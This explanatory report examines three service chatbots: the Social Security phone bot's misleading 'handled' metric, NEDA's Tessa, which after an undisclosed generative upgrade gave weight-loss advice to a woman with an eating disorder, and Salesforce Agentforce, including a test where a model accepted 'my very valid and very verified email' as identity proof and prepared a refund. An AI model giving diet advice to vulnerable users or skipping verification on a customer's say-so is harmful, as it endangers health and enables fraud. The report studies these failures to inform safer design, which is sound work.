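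Even an accurate count would not show how many callers got what they needed. In the audit, a call is "handled" if the automated system served the caller and did not route the call to an employee. It is "abandoned" in the automated system only if the caller hung up without giving a response or completing a task, which happened 3.8 million times from May to September 2025. A caller who asks a question, hears an irrelevant answer and hangs up has given a response, so the call apparently counts as handled.

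Consider 1,000 calls to each of two invented bots:

| What happened to the caller | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Got the right answer and hung up | 600 | 200 |
| Got a wrong answer and gave up | 50 | 450 |
| Reached an employee | 300 | 300 |
| Hung up without responding | 50 | 50 |
| **Counted as handled by automation** | **650** | **650** |

Bot A solves three times as many problems as Bot B, but both have "handled" 65 percent of calls. Suppose Bot B stops reliably recognising the word "agent", and 100 of the 300 callers who would have reached an employee give up instead. This failure improves both published measures. Bot B's handled share rises to 75 percent, and waits for an employee get shorter because fewer people are in the queue.

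Repeat calls inflate the count further. Someone who gives up on the bot twice and reaches an employee on the third call adds three to the total of "callers served", even though only one problem was solved.

A survey could distinguish between the two bots, but the agency offers its post-call survey only to people who have spoken to an employee. In fiscal 2025, 87 percent of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers served only by automation can leave feedback on the agency's website, which collects comments on all its services together. People who gave up on a phone bot are probably among the least likely to leave feedback there, particularly if they called because they could not use the website.

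The agency has better evidence available. It told the auditors that it routinely reviews transcripts of callers' conversations with the automated system. Reviewers could take a random sample of these, label whether each caller's problem was solved, and check how many of those callers phoned again within a week.

This phone line has had the problem for a long time. An earlier report by the SSA Office of the Inspector General quotes a 2005 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Since 2002 the line's automated menus had received more calls each year but completed fewer, and in 2004 callers abandoned nearly half of the calls that went to automation. The GAO could see the decline because it compared calls received with calls completed. The tax service has had a similar difficulty. Bramwell's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*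 reports that the Treasury's inspector general found the service's chatbot data unreliable and that the service had no performance measures for its chatbots.

### The agency's case

The agency's main argument is that it serves more people and answers them faster. The SSA Office of the Inspector General confirmed that the agency's published phone figures were accurate and that service had improved. Employees and automation together served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65 percent more than the year before. Waits fell considerably during 2025:

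| Measure | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Average time on hold, for callers who did not take a callback | 1 hour 40 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

The agency publicises the average speed of answer, which is much lower than the other two measures because it counts anyone who immediately accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. In fiscal 2025, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold for an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Another 23.8 million callers received callbacks. If all of those count as zero, the average is about 17 minutes, close to the published figure of roughly 15. But all three measures fell, so waits did get shorter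 for people who reached an employee.

It is unclear how much of the drop in waiting times came from the bot. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. The bot had already been running since April. It presumably relieved employees of some simple questions, but the figures don't measure how many of the callers it kept out of the queue got an answer.

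### The critics' case

Critics argue that the agency launched the bot too early. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that her team had been developing a similar bot. They wanted to tidy the source material on policies and regulations before launching it, so that its answers would be consistent and accurate. Kathleen Romig, a former agency official, heard from a former executive that the agency had used its standard answers without adapting them to individual situations. The four senators wrote that the bot had reportedly undergone little pilot testing.

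Some of this is second-hand, and the critics include political opponents and officials of the previous administration, but AARP's tests give them some independent support. In about 25 calls, the bot sometimes failed on basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, and sometimes confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a programme for people with low incomes. Cleaner source material might have prevented some of these errors, but it would not have helped McGing unless someone had also added an answer to his question or given him a working way to reach an employee.

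### Changes in 2026

In January 2026 the Social Security Administration (2026) announced that technology improvements allowed 90 percent of calls to be "resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks". The audit had used "handled", which does not imply that the caller's problem was solved. The percentage also depends on which calls are counted. In fiscal 2025, automation and callbacks accounted for about 86 percent of the calls the agency served but only 63 percent of those it received, because callers abandoned many calls and got a busy signal on others.

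Reported waits have continued to fall. The average speed of answer was 0.6 minutes in July 2026, and the Social Security Administration (2026) reported that no callers had received a busy signal for four months. Its announcement did not include the callback time or the share of automated calls that solved the caller's problem. In October, Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026) carried an agency statement that it had "enhanced its automated telephone services", without details.

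The Social Security Administration's *FY 2027 President's Budget* includes money for "intelligent call routing" on the national line and for connecting the line to a system of customer records. This connection could let an employee see what a caller had already asked the bot, so the caller would not have to start again.

The inspector general's office is now examining the bot's accuracy, which its 2025 audit did not test. Anderson (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2026 4th Quarter Office of Audit Work Plan*, describes a review of whether the line's voice system accurately recognises callers' inquiries and responds to them. The office had included this review in earlier plans but never started it. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Ongoing Audits/Reviews* now lists it as under way, with completion planned for between July and September 2027, more than two years after the bot began answering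 calls.

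## Tessa: an eating-disorder chatbot that gained generated answers

If the Social Security Administration's account is right, its phone bot can give callers an irrelevant answer but cannot invent one. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, believed the same about Tessa, a chatbot on its website. In May 2023 Tessa gave weight-loss advice to a woman with a history of eating disorders, and NEDA took the chatbot down. Cass, the company that ran the software, had added a feature in 2022 that could write new answers, but NEDA says Cass never told it about the feature.

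Researchers had already published a randomised trial of Tessa and a study of its transcripts. Both covered the earlier, scripted version, which is why much more is known about how Tessa behaved before the change than after it.

### The scripted course

Tessa delivered a course called Body Positive, which aimed to prevent eating disorders in at-risk women aged 18 to 30. The software started the course's introduction and eight conversations in a fixed order, and the conversations covered subjects such as exercise, bingeing and critical comments. Researchers adapted the course from an online version that had worked better with human moderators (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). According to the medical news site MDedge, the moderators spent more than 45 minutes with participants, which made the course hard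 to offer widely. The researchers hoped a chatbot could supply some of the same encouragement.

The researchers wrote Tessa's conversations, but Cass, then called X2AI, supplied the platform, which had its own modules. Separate modules responded to signs of a crisis, swearing, questions, and requests to stop receiving reminders. Particular words or characters triggered them, such as "unsubscribe" or a question mark. The platform could also classify a comment as positive, negative or unsure, which let the script select among prewritten replies. So even before Tessa could generate text, a conversation could pass from the researchers' script to the company's modules and back.

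Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments. Seven members of the team divided up the transcripts each month and checked them for bugs and inappropriate replies. They relied on their own judgement and did not measure how much they agreed with each other, so the study describes Tessa's failures but does not establish how often they happened.

### Keywords that interrupted a lesson

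In one lesson, Tessa asked users to think of a recent conversation that included negative talk about bodies, and to say how they could respond differently next time. One user planned to move on from such thoughts and added, "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations." The words "hurting myself" triggered the crisis module, which asked about recent thoughts of suicide. The user answered no, then answered no again when the module asked whether they wanted to stop talking. The lesson should then have resumed, but the conversation looped for ten more lines, until the user wrote "I broke the bot" and left. They did not return.

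The false alarm alone would have delayed the user by a few seconds. The loop did more damage because the software could not return to the question it had interrupted.

Another user answered the same question with "I could change the subject", and the platform treated this as a command to leave the lesson. A third described how they would answer a brother's taunts and quoted a swear word, and the swearing module asked if they could continue respectfully. Each time, Tessa had just asked what the user might say or do. That context would have shown that the words were part of an answer, but the modules apparently checked only for keywords.

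The team switched off the platform's responses to trigger words unrelated to the course. They kept the crisis module because it might identify a real crisis, though they knew it could activate by mistake again.

This was sensible because removing the swearing module did users almost no harm, while removing the crisis module could have left a suicidal person without a referral to a hotline. The crisis module fired nine times during the study, about once in every 5,800 comments, so false alarms were rare. That count excludes anyone who described a crisis in words not on the list. The team could have reduced the harm from false alarms by having the module ask its question once and then resume the lesson.

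The opt-out failed for a different reason. A user who received a reminder about the study's eligibility survey wrote "STOP", and Tessa offered to try something else. After three more demands, it confirmed that the user wanted no further contact, replied that it understood, and then sent the survey question again. The exchange continued for another 18 lines. Chan and colleagues found that the malfunction began only after they introduced a system-wide reminder in January 2020 for people who had not entered a study ID. Most likely the new reminder did not check who had opted out. The opt-out had presumably covered every unprompted message until then, so the reminder would have made it incomplete even though nobody had changed it.

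### Praise for harmful answers

Some of Tessa's failures involved no handoff to a language model. In one lesson, Tessa asked for a small goal for healthy eating. A user wrote "Don't eat", and Tessa congratulated them on their hard work. The script gave a standard reply to whatever the user typed, and its writers had expected a goal worth praising. In another lesson, a user said they had felt best about their body when they were underweight. Tessa called it "awesome" that they could remember feeling confident.

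The team replaced much of the praise with neutral wording. After the change, Tessa thanked the user for thinking about the question. The new reply no longer praised a plan to stop eating, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it did not address the plan either.

They also used the platform's classifier more, so that discouraged comments would get more supportive replies. But the classifier also made mistakes. When Tessa invited users to post an unretouched photo of themselves, the classifier counted "No, sorry" as agreement, and Tessa replied "Great!" Even an accurate classifier might miss the danger when a user fondly recalls being underweight, because the comment sounds positive.

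Tessa's most common problem was handling comments and questions its writers had not anticipated. One user asked whether to eat when hungry or to have three meals and two snacks a day, since "those aren't the same". Tessa replied with a chart for rating hunger. It told other users that it had no answer yet. The team rewrote these replies to admit the limitation and direct users back to the last prompt, which was safe but left the questions unanswered. A generative question-and-answer feature is meant to answer such questions.

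The reviews took at most 60 hours of reading over six months, plus time for meetings and changes. From 10 March 2020 onwards, the team found several errors, all minor, in 26,305 lines of user comments. An earlier abstract of the study by Chan and colleagues reported no evidence that fixing bugs improved users' outcomes, and the final article justifies the changes mainly as a way to avoid frustrating users. It also recommends reviewing transcripts even after a chatbot is "finalized", because any later change may introduce new faults.

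### The randomised trial

Researchers led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft tested whether the scripted course worked (*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, 2021). They randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list and followed them for six months. According to MDedge, the groups had 352 and 348 women, and the average age was 21.

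| Outcome | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | Larger reduction with Tessa (*d* = 0.20) | Larger reduction with Tessa (*d* = 0.19) |
| Overall eating-disorder symptoms | Larger reduction with Tessa (*d* = 0.29) | No significant difference |
| Odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder | 2.37 times as high with Tessa | 2.13 times as high with Tessa |

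The course made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far women had adopted thinness as an ideal.

The measure *d* gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and 0.20 is small. If the changes followed a normal distribution, about 58 percent of the women who used Tessa improved more than the average woman on the waiting list, compared with the 50 percent expected if Tessa had no effect. The odds ratio of 2.37 sounds more impressive. If 80 percent of the waiting-list group had stayed free of a disorder (odds of 4 to 1), that ratio would mean about 90 percent of the Tessa group had done so (odds of about 9.5 to 1). That would be a worthwhile benefit from a cheap course.

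The trial's main weakness is that it compared Tessa with a waiting list. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist on NEDA's board, told MDedge that this design could not show whether Tessa was better than other interventions. NEDA had also helped fund the trial. Still, the results were a reasonable basis for offering the course to women like those who took part. Fitzsimmons-Craft called the rollout the fastest move from research to practice she had seen.

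### From launch to withdrawal

The sequence of events below draws on The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), WYSU's public-radio report *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), and a timeline in Reddy and Reddy's *Preventing Another Tessa* (2025).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | NEDA offers Tessa on its website | The Wall Street Journal |
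| Later in 2022 | Cass adds a generative component | The Wall Street Journal |
| October 2022 | NEDA forwards a complaint that Tessa recommends "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones; the wording soon disappears | WYSU |
| Early 2023 | According to Cass, NEDA reports an unsuitable generated answer and Cass deals with it | WYSU |
| 31 March 2023 | NEDA tells volunteers that it will close its human helpline and expand its use of Tessa | WYSU |
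| 29 May 2023 | Sharon Maxwell publishes her conversation with Tessa | Reddy and Reddy |
| 30 May 2023 | NEDA withdraws Tessa | WYSU |
| Early June 2023 | Cass's chief executive confirms that Tessa had a generative component | The Wall Street Journal |

Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa after hearing that the helpline would close. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, its answer mentioned "healthy eating habits". She asked for details, and it gave her tips that included a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie deficit. She says Tessa continued even after she told it she had an eating disorder (Gizmodo, *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*). The psychologist Alexis Conason got similar advice from Tessa (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts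 down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*).

NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's accurate report of a dangerous fault because it was confident in Tessa's script. Its head of communications, Sarah Chase, had already told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script", and she publicly called Maxwell's account a lie. Chase apologised and deleted the comments after Maxwell sent screenshots.

### What the charity and the company dispute

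NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says the charity was never told about the change and would not have approved it. She told TheWrap (*Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*) that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Michiel Rauws, Cass's chief executive, says the change was part of a systems upgrade that NEDA's contract covered.

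Both could be telling the truth as they understand it. The contract may allow upgrades in general terms without mentioning generated answers, and the press reports do not quote the relevant clause. But even if Cass had permission to make the upgrade, that does not show it told the customer what the upgrade would do, and Rauws does not appear to have pointed to any notice from the company.

His early statements also lend NEDA's account some support. Thompson quoted him as still trying to determine how "a closed system" had delivered such content. According to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), a reporter asked him whether Cass had added any AI to Tessa, and he replied that some of the company's chatbots had generative AI but did not say whether Tessa was one of them. He confirmed the following week that it was. NEDA, which had no access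 to the software, could hardly have known about the feature if Cass's own chief executive was slow to identify it.

NEDA's account also has a weakness. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that 5,200 people had used Tessa before the last weekend in May without complaining to the organisation, but NEDA had passed on the complaint about snacks seven months earlier.

The two sides also disagree about where that snack advice came from. Rauws says it was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it and that it was not part of their programme. Both statements could be true if the text came from one of Cass's own modules, since the platform had included prewritten replies from the start that the researchers had not written. In that case, a scripted reply had not necessarily been approved by eating-disorder experts. NEDA could have discovered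 this in October 2022 by asking the researchers whether they had written the text.

Rauws says that, in the early 2023 incident, NEDA notified Cass of a generated answer that fell outside its guidelines. Thompson says she does not know what he is referring to, and he declined to give details, citing a user's privacy. Even if Rauws is right, someone at NEDA could have reported a bad answer without realising that software had composed it.

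Rauws also defended the feature's safeguards, saying that Cass had restricted its data to authoritative sources, added disclaimers to generated answers and, when users reported flaws, fixed them in less than an hour. These measures did not address the main danger, which was giving weight-loss advice to people seeking help with an eating disorder. Authoritative sources commonly recommend gradual weight loss through a moderate calorie deficit, and The Wall Street Journal notes that this could be safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. A disclaimer recommending a doctor does not remove the advice, and a reported flaw is fixed only after someone has read the answer.

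Three organisations shared responsibility for what Tessa told people. University researchers had written the course but were no longer involved in developing the chatbot, Cass operated it for free, and NEDA offered it to the public. Cass was best placed to prevent the failure because it alone knew what had changed. But NEDA was still assuring people that Tessa could not leave its script, so it needed a way to check that this was still true. Reading transcripts every month, as the researchers had done, would have given it a reasonable chance of noticing the change.

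### Could the scripted version go "off the rails"?

Fitzsimmons-Craft told WYSU that the original Tessa "couldn't go off the rails", because her team had written all its responses in advance. It therefore could not have composed a weight-loss plan for Maxwell, but it could still send an approved sentence at the wrong moment, as it did when it answered "Don't eat" with praise. Experts can check every line of a script without foreseeing every comment it might be sent in reply to.

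In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based because it used an AI classifier to choose some replies. Their evidence is an exchange in which a user described hating their appearance and having no friends, and Tessa told them to keep recognising their great qualities. This is a poor example because, according to Chan and colleagues, that was a standard positive reply, and the team used the classifier to help fix the problem. A classifier that chooses between prewritten replies can choose badly, but it cannot generate new advice, such as a diet.

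A bigger problem with the claim is that it covered only the part the researchers controlled. Thompson told Yahoo Life, in *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023), that when Tessa did not understand a message, it would say so and would not look for new content. That describes the old fallback. Rauws called the 2022 addition an "enhanced question and answer feature", and it probably replaced or extended the platform's existing function for recognising questions. If so, Cass could have left every lesson as the researchers wrote it, while an unexpected question that used to get "I don't yet know how to answer that" now got generated advice.

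Gizmodo's test fits this explanation. Tessa failed to respond to statements such as "I hate my body" but gave detailed answers to Maxwell's questions. A few conversations are not enough to confirm the explanation, and the press accounts do not explain what triggered the feature.

### Why the trial said nothing about the new answers

If the new feature generated a share *g* of Tessa's replies, and a share *h* of those were harmful, it made *g* × *h* of all replies harmful, in addition to any harm from the script. In the trial, *g* was zero, so the trial provided no information about *h*. Recruiting ten times as many women would not have changed that.

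The only published figure for the later version comes from Cass, which found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged over the last weekend in May. That is 0.1 percent, but the 25,000 includes users' messages and scripted replies. If half the messages came from Tessa and it generated one in ten of those, about 2 percent of its 1,250 generated answers would have been unhealthy. The risk to each user would be higher still, because one person may receive many answers.

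Cass said many people were testing Tessa that weekend by asking about weight loss and healthy eating, so the rate may have been lower in normal use. But people worried about their weight are likely to ask such questions in earnest, as some had in 2019 and 2020.

The users had changed as well. The researchers had designed the course for people at risk of an eating disorder and screened out those who already had one. The Wall Street Journal reports that NEDA offered Tessa only to at-risk visitors. But before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that it would also be available to people who screened positive for a disorder, and by May 2023 Maxwell could simply open the text box and start typing. Advice that might do little harm to some of the women in the trial could cause a relapse in someone with anorexia.

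Even a trial of the generative version could have missed the problem. If none of 352 users received dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 0.85 percent at the 95 percent confidence limit, or 44 of 5,200 users. With the scripted version, experts could read every reply in advance instead of waiting for a rare one to appear. They could no longer do this once the software could compose replies, so Cass or NEDA would have needed new evidence, for instance from rerunning a fixed set of risky questions after each update.

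### Later assessments

Researchers still disagree about what Tessa was. *Private Yet Social* (2024) treats its failure as a warning about large language models. Reddy and Reddy call Tessa a scripted, non-generative flow, and Linardon (2026), in *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, also describes the withdrawn chatbot as rule-based. Rauws's confirmation means that "rule-based" is wrong for the version NEDA withdrew. A language model most likely produced its answers, though Rauws did not name one. The distinction affects the remedy, because proofreading the script would not have stopped answers that were not in it.

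The same confusion weakens the commentary *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*. No trial had validated the model that gave the advice, but the commentary cites the case as proof that AI models can have flaws even after validation in randomised trials. Sharp, Torous and West make the sounder point that results for a rule-based chatbot may not apply to an AI one, and that results for an AI chatbot may not hold after a software upgrade.

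Reddy and Reddy partly blame weak control over changes, and propose a filter that checks answers before users see them. They tested several versions on 50 unsafe requests, using a small language model. Strict instructions to the model blocked 11, a keyword filter on the user's message blocked 26, and having a model judge the finished answer blocked all 50. Checking answers suits this case because Maxwell's opening question was harmless, so a filter on questions would probably have let it through.

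The test is too small and artificial to support the paper's conclusion that such checks are enough to prevent "another Tessa". A language model wrote the requests. The results also do not show how many safe requests each filter blocked, and a filter that blocked everything would also have scored 50 out of 50. Besides, NEDA believed that Tessa generated no answers, so it had no reason to ask for a filter on them.

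### How comparable chatbots work now

Several newer chatbots for eating disorders have kept to scripts. JEM, described in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026), teaches short exercises for managing thoughts and emotions. It offers menus and uses Google's Dialogflow to match typed messages to prewritten conversations. When it finds no match, it calls itself "a simple bot", points the user to its buttons and lists crisis services. If it detects signs of suicidal intent, it interrupts the conversation with the same contacts, which users can also get by pressing a button.

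JEM's fallback is as unhelpful as the original Tessa's for someone with an unusual question, but it gives useful information to someone whose crisis the software fails to recognise. Users reported no adverse events during the first six months in each country, which covered about 8,200 sessions in total. This is only weak evidence of safety, because the service was anonymous and reporting was voluntary. Sharp and colleagues know of no public use of Tessa since 2023.

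ED ESSI, a 30-minute chatbot session for people waiting for treatment, also followed a script. Health professionals and people who had recovered from eating disorders helped design it, and considered prewritten responses the safest approach. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 60 participants in which ED ESSI reduced symptoms more than information sheets on the same topics did. The sheets were a stronger comparison than Tessa's waiting list, though the trial was small and participants knew which group they were in.

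Other teams use language models throughout. *Collective Voice* (2025) describes two chatbots whose instructions prohibit diagnoses, meal plans and weight-loss advice, and require them to refer users with clinical questions to a clinician. These instructions cover the topic Tessa got wrong, but the model can fail to follow them. Linardon's review cites a system for parents of young people with anorexia that gave clinically appropriate answers to 92 percent of 477 hypothetical questions. The review also cites a study in which up to 60 percent of language models' outputs reinforced preoccupation with calories, portions or rigid food rules.

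Unlike the later version of Tessa, Therabot, a generative chatbot for mental health, was tested in a randomised trial in which participants received generated answers. Linardon reports that it reduced concern about weight compared with a waiting list, among adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*, more than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours helping to refine Therabot.

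It may not apply to later versions, however, and an operator that rents a model from another company may not control when the version changes. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* reports that replies from Anthropic's Claude became more personable during data collection and suggests that an update was the cause.

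## Salesforce Agentforce: context lost in transfer and steps left out

Unlike NEDA, which did not know that Tessa could generate answers, businesses that use Agentforce know they have a language model and choose which facts their scripts pass to it. Agentforce is a platform for building customer-service assistants. Salesforce, which mainly sells software for keeping customer records, launched it in 2024. By August 2026 it was worth about $1.2 billion a year to Salesforce, according to TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch*.

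### What the script passes to the model

Salesforce uses an invented company, QuantumConnect, to show developers how the handoff works. The company's scripted bot looks up support cases and logs new ones. A third option, "Talk to an expert", leads to one of three language-model assistants, which handle technical support, billing and general questions.

This handoff passes two values, an identifier for the chat and the category of help the customer chose. QuantumConnect itself has to set up the transfer of the category. It adds an Inquiry Category field to the Messaging Session, Salesforce's record of each chat. It then builds a flow that fills the field and connects that flow to the bot's dialogue. Another flow reads the field and picks the assistant.

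Storing a value in the session record does not by itself pass it to the model. According to a Salesforce training course, "context variables" pull values from the record, and the assistant's actions take those variables as inputs. Salesforce's *Send Agent Variables with the Agent API* describes a setting for whether outside software may set a given variable and another for whether the variable's value appears in the model's prompt.

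A fact can be lost because nobody copied it to the record, because no variable reads it, or because the variable isn't included in the prompt. QuantumConnect's bot asks for an email address when a customer checks a case, but the instructions map only the chat identifier and the category. QuantumConnect's final test confirms that the context reached the session record. A better test would ask the assistant something it could answer only if the model had received the value.

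An unmapped value may cause no error, because the variable keeps its default. In a bank-transfer example from Salesforce's guide for software architects, text starts empty, numbers start at zero, and the variable that permits a transfer starts as false. That last default is safe, but a default of zero can be dangerous for a price. If the invented shop forgot to map the price of its $140 boots, the price would stay at $0 and fall under the $100 limit on automatic refunds. The bank-transfer script avoids this problem by rejecting amounts of zero or less.

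Other companies' products work similarly. IBM requires developers to declare each variable, refer to it in the assistant's instructions and send it again on every turn. Microsoft's *Hand off to Salesforce Einstein bot* describes an even narrower connection, in which a Salesforce bot forwards any query it does not recognize to a Microsoft assistant and relays the answer. The Salesforce bot still controls transfers to employees.

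### Why a missing field leads to wrong decisions

The flow holds the full dialogue state, while the model has only the transcript, or the recent part of it, and any fields passed to it. The transcript usually includes the order number and the last question, but may not include the result of a check that ran silently.

Suppose the shop's flow compares every order with a list of suspected frauds. Two customers type the same messages and get the same replies, but one of the orders is on the list. If the flow does not pass on the result, the model receives identical input for both customers and has no basis for treating them differently. A more capable model would have the same problem, so the flow needs to pass on every field that could change the right decision.

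Handing control back from the model to the flow needs its own mapping. A customer might tell the model that she meant order 482173, not 482137. Unless something writes the new number into the flow's slot, the flow will resume with the old one. In Salesforce's interface for outside software, most context variables are read-only once the session has started, so the correction has to be stored somewhere else that the flow will read.

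### The identity check, lost and then carried too far

Suppose that after the emailed code matches, the invented shop's returns flow also asks whether the customer wants a refund to her card or store credit. She types 550917, which matches, but then asks how long a card refund takes instead of answering the next question. The router hands her to the model with her order number but without the result of the identity check, because nobody has mapped it.

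The model tells her it takes five days, and she replies, "Card, then." If the flow takes over again and uses the data from the handoff, it finds the default value, "not verified", and emails her another code. She has to verify again, but the shop loses no money.

The result could be worse if the model can issue refunds itself and has only a written instruction to verify customers first. It must then judge from the conversation whether the customer has passed the check. Phil Mui, who leads software engineering for Agentforce, describes an example in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* (2026). In early 2025, an engineer testing a refund assistant typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the model accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund.

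The shop could fix the lost check by passing a variable that marks the customer's identity as verified. Agentforce variables are global, and any part of the assistant can read and set them, according to Salesforce's training material. If the customer then asks to return a jacket from order 482173, which her sister placed from another email address, the identity variable stays set when the order number changes. The flow then refunds the jacket without emailing the sister a code.

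| Moment | Order number | If the shop stores "verified" | If the shop stores the order that the code covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code matches for the boots | 482137 | Verified | 482137 |
| Customer switches to the jacket | 482173 | Still verified | Still 482137 |
| Flow decides what to do | 482173 | Refunds without a new code | Finds that the numbers differ and emails a new code |

Passing more state fixes the boots problem but causes the jacket problem. The shop needs to record what each check covered and compare that record with the current order before paying.

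### Vivint's missing surveys

A model can also skip a step when it has all the information it needs. Vivint, an American home-security company, instructed its Agentforce assistant to send customers a satisfaction survey after every interaction, but it sometimes did not. Wallstreetcn's *"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025), a detailed summary of Aaron Holmes and Kevin McLaughlin's December 2025 report for The Information on Salesforce's difficulties, gives no cause for the missing surveys. It says that Vivint and Salesforce set up "deterministic triggers", fixed rules that send the survey every time.

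Salesforce's *Agentforce helps Vivint deliver seamless customer service day and night* says that the assistant went live for selected customers in June 2025 and now resolves 20 percent of cases by itself. It does not mention missing surveys, but it does say that the assistant had trouble transferring customers to an employee when they asked and requesting feedback "rather than assuming a response". The team dealt with both problems by revising the instructions and monitoring conversations.

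The feedback problem and the survey problem may well be the same. If so, the team may have tried new instructions first and added a trigger when those were not enough. Neither account gives the number of missing surveys, so the case shows that the model left out a required step but not how often.

A missing survey does the customer little harm, but it may distort Vivint's results. If the model omits the survey more often after long and difficult conversations, the unhappiest customers will receive the fewest surveys. The transfer problem was more serious because it could leave a customer stuck with the assistant, much as John McGing was with the Social Security bot.

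### The limit of eight instructions

Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, claimed that models start to omit instructions when given more than eight. This claim also comes from The Information's report, and Wallstreetcn's summary cites no test to support the number.

Salesforce's published advice is less exact. Kharrat and van Leuken, two of its product directors, recommend five to ten instructions for each part of an assistant, depending on how complex the instructions are and whether they conflict. They also warn that the model receives separate instructions in no particular order. If one instruction is "check the interviewers' availability" and another is "then propose slots", the model may not link "then" to the availability check. Designers who need steps to happen in order have to put them in a single instruction or in code.

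Experiments confirm the decline but do not support a universal limit of eight. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring the model to include a certain keyword. The strongest models held steady up to a point and then got worse more quickly. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) explains that such counts are hard to compare because instructions differ in difficulty and adding more often makes the task itself harder. For example, including a keyword is easier than working out whether a customer qualifies for a refund.

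Operators could also notice a problem at around eight instructions even if the agent is no less likely to follow each one at that point. According to a Salesforce article, an agent will follow instructions 95 percent of the time. If that rate applied separately to each of eight instructions, the agent would miss at least one in about a third of conversations (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34 percent).

### Losing the thread after a digression

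The best source for the claim about "drift" is *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, an interview with Mui that Salesforce published in October 2025, two months before The Information's report. Mui gives the example of a home builder's assistant that is helping someone fill out an inquiry form. If the person asks, "How's the weather in Austin?", the assistant may never return to the form. Mui calls the problem common among customers with complex deployments but gives no figures.

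Kharrat and van Leuken explain that the model chooses which part of the assistant should respond to each message. A question about the weather belongs to none of the visible parts, so a hidden part for off-topic remarks, which has no actions, takes over. The customer's next message then has to lead the model back to the form.

In the older version of Agentforce, no program kept track of the form. Salesforce's guide for architects says an assistant could lose information it had already collected and make the user start again, or return to a step the user had finished. The guide also says the older version acted solely on the latest message. This is probably an exaggeration, since Kharrat and van Leuken describe a reasoning engine that automatically receives recent messages and the results of earlier actions. But a transcript is still less reliable than an exact record of which fields are complete.

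Salesforce also uses "drift" in another sense, for a change in an assistant's behaviour as it was given new material. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes an assistant that quizzed the company's salespeople and began to fixate on minor technical details from long documents. This is not evidence that digressions make assistants abandon a task.

### Fixed triggers and Agent Script

Salesforce's remedy is to stop relying on the model for required steps. Its new version of Agentforce, generally available since February 2026, includes a programming language called Agent Script. Designers use it to write, in the same file, logic instructions that run as code every time their conditions hold and prompt instructions that the model interprets.

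A simplified script for the shop's refunds might look like this:

```
before_reasoning:
    set @variables.may_refund = False
    if @variables.order_number != "" and @variables.verified_order == @variables.order_number:
        set @variables.may_refund = True

reasoning:
    instructions:
        | Answer questions about returns. Be friendly and brief.
    actions:
        issue_refund
            available when @variables.may_refund == True
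```

The first block runs before the model does anything. It permits a refund only if the order that the code covered is the current order. The check for an empty order number is needed because both variables start out empty, and two empty values would match. A full version would also test the price.

The last line is a guard that removes the refund action from the model's options while `may_refund` is false, so the customer cannot talk the model into using it. The model still decides how to word its replies, how to interpret "put it back on my Visa", and whether to answer a question about delivery first. Mui suggests that designers consider how much judgement the model can be allowed at each step. It can have a lot in finding a friendly way to ask for an order number, but none in deciding whether someone has proved their identity.

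A guard stops an action from happening too early, but the model may still never choose it. Vivint wanted an action to happen every time, so it needed a trigger.

The position of a trigger in the script also matters. The natural place for a survey is the `after_reasoning` block, which runs once the model has finished. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* says that this block runs "on every request", but the guide for architects describes an exception. If the model shows the customer an action's output directly, using a setting called `is_displayable`, the software leaves the loop immediately and skips the block. A rule placed there to stop surveys being missed would therefore still sometimes fail to run.

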